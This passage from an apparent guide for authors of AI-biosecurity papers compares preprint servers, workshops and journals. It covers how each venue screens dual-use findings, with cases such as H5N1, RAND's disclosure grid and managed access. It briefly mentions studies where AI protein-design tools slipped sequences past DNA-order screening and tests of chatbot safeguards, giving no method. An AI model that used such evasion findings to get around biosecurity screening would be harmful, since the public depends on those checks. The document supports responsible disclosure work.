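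Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas a university address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). A public-health researcher may not know anyone who can endorse them. A co-author who has already posted in the same section doesn't need an endorsement, which is another practical reason to write with a computer scientist.

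Several other routes remain open for the policy paper:

- **A position-paper track.** NeurIPS has one, and acceptance there should satisfy arXiv. In 2026 the organisers used detection software to enforce limits on AI-written text, and NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 papers, 18.4% of all submissions, without review. Another 123 sets of authors had to show that people had done substantial work on the paper.
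- **A general repository.** *moderating principles* recommends Zenodo, which accepts work from any field, and medRxiv for papers on health applications. medRxiv sounds like a better home for the chatbot experiment than for the policy paper.
- **A university repository.** The Stanford Digital Repository advertises itself to Stanford authors affected by arXiv's rule and gives a deposited preprint a DOI, the permanent identifier that lets others cite it, straight away.
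- **A workshop's own website.** The NeurIPS biosecurity workshop made its accepted papers public on OpenReview, the site that handled its submissions, so position papers that arXiv might have refused were still free to read.

All of these make the paper public, but fewer AI researchers will come across it because they habitually check arXiv and not Zenodo. This matters little to an author who only needs a link to send to officials.

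### One proposal written for two audiences

Authors don't always have to choose between a machine-learning venue and a journal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data about pathogens into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", according to how much the data would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would carry no restrictions. Restrictions would tighten at each higher level, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. The team presented the proposal as a poster at the NeurIPS workshop in December 2025. *Science* then published a Policy Forum essay, "Biological data governance in an age of AI", which the Center dates to 5 February 2026, and the workshop paper appeared on arXiv three days later.

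The nine authors include a law professor, researchers at RAND and the Center, and statisticians and chemists at Oxford. They wrote the workshop paper for people who build systems. It describes ten security techniques, from tamper-proof access logs to decoy records that reveal an intruder, and the drawbacks of most of them. It also covers secure computing environments where researchers bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. A Policy Forum essay is far too short for that much engineering detail, and most of its readers wouldn't want it. They need to know why data controls are worth the trouble and who should run them.

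The levels in the workshop version are based on the assumption that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain a certain ability. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will spread, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If that becomes common, they would have to revise the levels. Machine-learning reviewers are well placed to press this objection. Six of the nine authors had a separate experiment at the same workshop, on whether safeguards in a DNA model hold up, so the same audience could examine the evidence and the policy together.

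It is less clear why arXiv accepted the paper despite its rule. The paper is in the AI section, its only stated venue is a workshop, and much of it is a proposal. Moderators may have regarded the classification as original research, or the authors may have shown them an acceptance from elsewhere. A governance paper can therefore still get onto arXiv, at least when it has some technical substance.

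Pairs like this are possible because NeurIPS workshops are normally non-archival. CyberBio26 is stricter. Its call for papers excludes work that substantially overlaps with anything published or under review elsewhere, and authors may not submit a paper to another venue while CyberBio26 is reviewing it. Preprints are exempt, and authors may post one before or during review. Authors can also present findings published elsewhere as a two-page abstract, which stays out of the proceedings.

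An author who wants to reach both a machine-learning audience and readers of *Health Security* is safer presenting at a non-archival workshop first and then submitting to the journal. However, "non-archival" is the workshop's own label, and journal editors can decide for themselves what counts as prior publication. *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?* advises checking each venue's rules on simultaneous submission, and it is worth emailing the managing editor a link to the workshop version before submitting. The journal article should also contribute something the workshop paper didn't. For the chatbot experiment, the workshop paper could detail the models and scoring, and the journal article could report the full trial and its consequences for health agencies. Editors at both venues would reasonably object to two papers with the same results and argument under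 different titles.

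## How each venue handles findings that could be misused

When a paper is presented at a workshop and then published in a journal, the first release matters more for safety. If a hazardous test question from the chatbot experiment has been on a workshop's website since the autumn, cutting it from the journal version in the spring at an editor's request achieves very little. Authors therefore need to know what each venue checks before a paper becomes public.

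### What a journal editor can do

Screening at a journal usually begins when an editor or referee notices that a manuscript might help someone cause harm. The editor asks outside specialists for advice, then publishes the paper as it stands, asks the authors to remove or withhold some detail, or rejects it. For the chatbot experiment, an editor might readily accept the success rates but question an appendix of conversations in which the chatbot gave novices useful answers.

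The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) is the best recent account of how this works in practice. It summarises an April 2025 workshop on sharing computational biology, which had 250 participants from government, industry, universities and publishing. It records what individuals said, not findings the group agreed on.

Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described two cases. When *Science* received work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, the editor Barbara Jasny had no specific policy to follow. She consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and limited what the journal printed. An editor at *Nature* considered a paper on making opiates in yeast just as carefully and decided not to restrict it.

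Springer has a written policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, which requires the benefits of publishing hazardous information to outweigh the risks. It expects the risks to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely". Editors may send a manuscript to referees solely to judge its dual-use risk, and they can decline a paper or later correct, retract or remove it. Authors must disclose whether any regulation treats their study as dual-use research of concern, the official term for the most worrying kind of dual-use research, and name the authority that approved it.

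*Health Security* belongs to Sage, so Springer's policy doesn't apply to it. An author with a sensitive paper should ask the managing editor for the journal's current dual-use policy and who would do the review. A vague answer wouldn't make the journal unusual, since only a minority of life-science journals have written policies for assessing these risks, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021).

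### From the 2003 statement to the current US rules

Journal editors first set out a common position in February 2003, sixteen months after the anthrax letters. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that 32 of them had urged their colleagues to design ways to review security-sensitive papers. *Dual dual-use research of concern* lists the principles. Papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but editors should consider changing or refusing a paper if the potential harm outweighs the benefit to society. These principles conflict when the detail that lets a colleague repeat an experiment could also help an attacker.

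The conflict became public in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on modified H5N1 bird flu. A US advisory board first recommended withholding some details from the published papers and giving them only to people with a proven need. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* says this was hard to carry out because one laboratory was in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full text. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* adds that, under a 1985 directive, the US government could only classify research or leave it open. The journals eventually published both papers.

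*COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* observes that journals hardly ever reject papers on biosecurity grounds. The American Society for Microbiology set up a special committee after the H5N1 dispute, and by April 2025 it had asked for changes to manuscripts but rejected none over biosecurity concerns. A low rejection rate could mean that few papers are dangerous or that screening is weak, but the society's record shows that review can change a paper without blocking it.

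Federal rules have changed twice since the workshop's organisers began planning around them. In May 2024 the US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which are likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness. Executive Order 14292 rescinded the policy on 5 May 2025 and gave officials 120 days, until early September, to replace it. The replacement came in July 2026 and leaves out most purely computational work. Neither invented paper is therefore likely to need federal approval, and a publisher that asks for an approval number will probably be told there is none, which leaves the decision to the authors and the editor.

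### What arXiv, bioRxiv and NeurIPS check

arXiv receives about 20,000 papers a month. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told the workshop that the server uses AI to look for concerning research, but probably has fewer resources than the large teams that may be searching for weaknesses to exploit. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screens submissions for dangerous material and reviews them more closely as the apparent risk rises. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, who described that process, said that the servers need more resources and a better way of knowing what to worry about.

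NeurIPS relies more on its authors. In its 2025 checklist, it asked main-conference authors whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and reviewers could refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers. Workshop organisers run their own reviews, so a workshop poster may not get either check.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much dual-use content reaches bioRxiv despite its screening. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025, searched them for the names of listed agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, and kept the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 matches. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored each one three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria. Twelve criteria came from official definitions of risky research, and the team devised the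 other five, which concern practical detail. The team flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

That is 23% of a sample the team had already selected for suspicious words. If the other 1,361 matches were similar, and nothing outside the matches deserved a flag, about 1% of the whole collection would deserve one.

The team also scored papers that should score low. Random bioRxiv preprints without the search terms averaged 0.02 and random arXiv papers 0.001, compared with 1.16 for the thousand selected papers, so GPT-4.1 was clearly responding to the subject matter. But a second model, gpt-oss:120b, gave the selected papers an average of only 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average, so the number of flags depends heavily on which model does the scoring.

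GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The three runs reached 0.67, the minimum for tentative conclusions, on eight of the 17 criteria, and reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, on none. Two criteria have different names in different parts of the paper. Human experts did not check the scores on any large scale, and nobody assessed the full texts, where the methods are. Sharma and colleagues say that a flag shows what information is available, not whether anyone could use it. Their results support the case for better screening, but they are poor evidence of how much dangerous material is on the server. The keyword search would also miss many AI-biosecurity papers, since a paper can describe a risky model without naming a listed agent.

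### Journals compared with code repositories

Some workshop participants considered peer-reviewed journals generally safer than other outlets because journals have editors, expert referees and a procedure for withdrawing papers. A published article also stays as written, whereas anyone can copy code from a repository such as GitHub, change it and share the new version. Others replied that much of the code in such repositories is hard to run, so the concern is really about a few well-maintained packages.

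One participant objected that a journal's safeguards depend on its resources and can fail. They cited a 2025 article in *Cell* on a bat coronavirus, for which they considered the oversight insufficient. Because this was laboratory research, the example weakens confidence in journals but does not show that they are as risky as repositories.

Journals send authors to the repositories, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory said that most journals require researchers to release their models or code along with their results. Editors make exceptions for biosecurity, usually case by case. Valda Vinson of *Science*, who co-chaired the workshop's planning committee, said that "as journals, we don't really have a good general solution". Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist, thought that publication was far too late to stop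 anything, partly because authors who meet resistance at one journal can try others until one accepts.

### The DNA-screening study and managed access

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that AI design tools could get some harmful sequences past some of the software DNA suppliers use to check orders. Publishing this would help suppliers fix the weakness but would also alert attackers to it. Microsoft led the team, which included the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. The study was public as a preprint well before *Science* published it.

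James Diggans of Twist told the workshop that opinions in the long review varied widely and tended to follow each reviewer's own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. If five reviewers each objected to a different paragraph, all five paragraphs would be cut, even though four of the five reviewers would have kept any given one. Diggans was speaking six months before *Science* published, so his remarks can't cover all of the journal's own review. Much of the argument evidently took place before the preprint, which is the right order for safety.

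Diggans wanted formal norms for what counts as a serious information hazard, since reviewers otherwise talk past one another. The wording of the question may also affect how easily reviewers agree. EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, asked its outside reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones, and they reached agreement fairly easily. But a narrow question can produce agreement by leaving out the risks people disagree about.

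The authors kept some data and code out of the *Science* article and placed them under managed access. Researchers who want the material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, which checks who they are and why they need it. No one was available to screen requests in this way for the H5N1 papers.

Authors can also restrict access to sensitive material without a journal's involvement. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky biology requests, is on arXiv, but its developers have released only two paired examples from the 107 evaluations and restrict access to the rest. Dryad, a data repository whose curators check every submission, refers authors to controlled-access repositories when it declines to publish their data.

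Managed access has weaknesses. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that owners lose control of a file once anybody else has it. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative favours tiers of access that tighten with risk, but said such systems cost more than academic researchers or small companies can afford, and looked to governments to pay. Somebody also has to keep answering access requests years after the authors have moved on to other work.

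### RAND's method, applied to the chatbot experiment

Authors can make much of the decision about what to disclose before an editor sees the paper. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure developed for RAND's own research. The lead researcher fills in a short form on possible hazards and benefits with the project proposal, then a longer form within eight weeks of the start and before the project's midpoint. The team repeats both before publishing. The short form takes under half an hour and the longer one about an hour. Managers make the decision and can call in an independent review board for hard cases.

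The longer form produces two scores from 1 to 5, one for the likelihood of misuse and one for its consequences. Each score starts as the average of four answers. Suppose the chatbot team answers 3, 3, 2 and 4 on likelihood and 2, 2, 1 and 3 on consequences. The averages are 3 and 2, which fall in the intermediate group on a five-by-five grid.

| Risk group | RAND's recommendation | For the chatbot experiment |
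|---|---|---|
| Low | No restriction | Publish everything, including the tasks |
| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous information | Publish the results; withhold hazardous tasks and transcripts |
| High | Share only with selected people who need to know | Brief the model's developer and government testers; no public paper |
| Critical | Don't do the research | Cancel at the proposal stage |

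For the intermediate group, RAND gives methodology as an example of what to leave out. Taken literally, that would make a trial's result impossible to judge. The team should separate the trial's method from its biology. It can publish how it recruited and randomised participants and calculated the averages, which model participants used, and how often the model refused, while withholding the tasks and the most helpful answers. The policy paper would probably leave the procedure at the first question, whether the project is likely to create an information hazard, though a paper that identifies the easiest gap in the rules to exploit might have to continue.

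The scores look more exact than they are. Atanda and colleagues point out that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance fall into the same box, although the second is a hundred times higher. They recommend extra care with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, which the grid can place in the intermediate group alongside much milder ones. They tried the questions on RAND projects and in a tabletop exercise, but they don't report whether two teams would score the same study the same way. Given what Diggans saw, the teams might well disagree. Still, people using the forms have to write down why they want something removed, so an author can dispute their reasons.

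### Is a biosecurity journal the safer choice?

*Health Security* should be better than most journals at finding people who recognise a biological hazard. Gigi Gronvall, whom the publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, listed as an associate editor in 2024, presented the history of dual-use disputes at the workshop. But expertise doesn't always lead to more cuts. Gronvall argued that restrictions also have drawbacks, and that some of the gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows exist because the research has been so hard to do.

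Even good review can't undo the release of a preprint. Sigurðsson said that material on arXiv is copied and archived at once, and that removing a paper can draw attention to its problems, so leaving it up is sometimes safer. Journals also make mistakes. Sean Ekins, who owns a drug-discovery company, told the workshop about an article describing how the company's AI model could design toxic molecules. Despite review and attempts to censor it, the article went online by accident and stayed free to read for a month. Ekins later refused requests for help with malicious uses, including chemical weapons.

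Cutting detail also hinders later research, whichever journal asks for it. If the chatbot team withholds its tasks completely, no other laboratory can reuse them to test a newer model. Managed access mostly solves this, provided that competent researchers who don't know the authors can pass the checks.

An author who wants a biosecurity editor's opinion on a hazardous detail has to ask before posting anything, which may delay the arXiv preprint. One compromise is to post a version without the tasks and offer the full set to the journal's reviewers in confidence. The author should ask who those reviewers will be. Vinson said that editors can consider geopolitics when choosing reviewers, to avoid sending dual-use research to people with links to hostile states.
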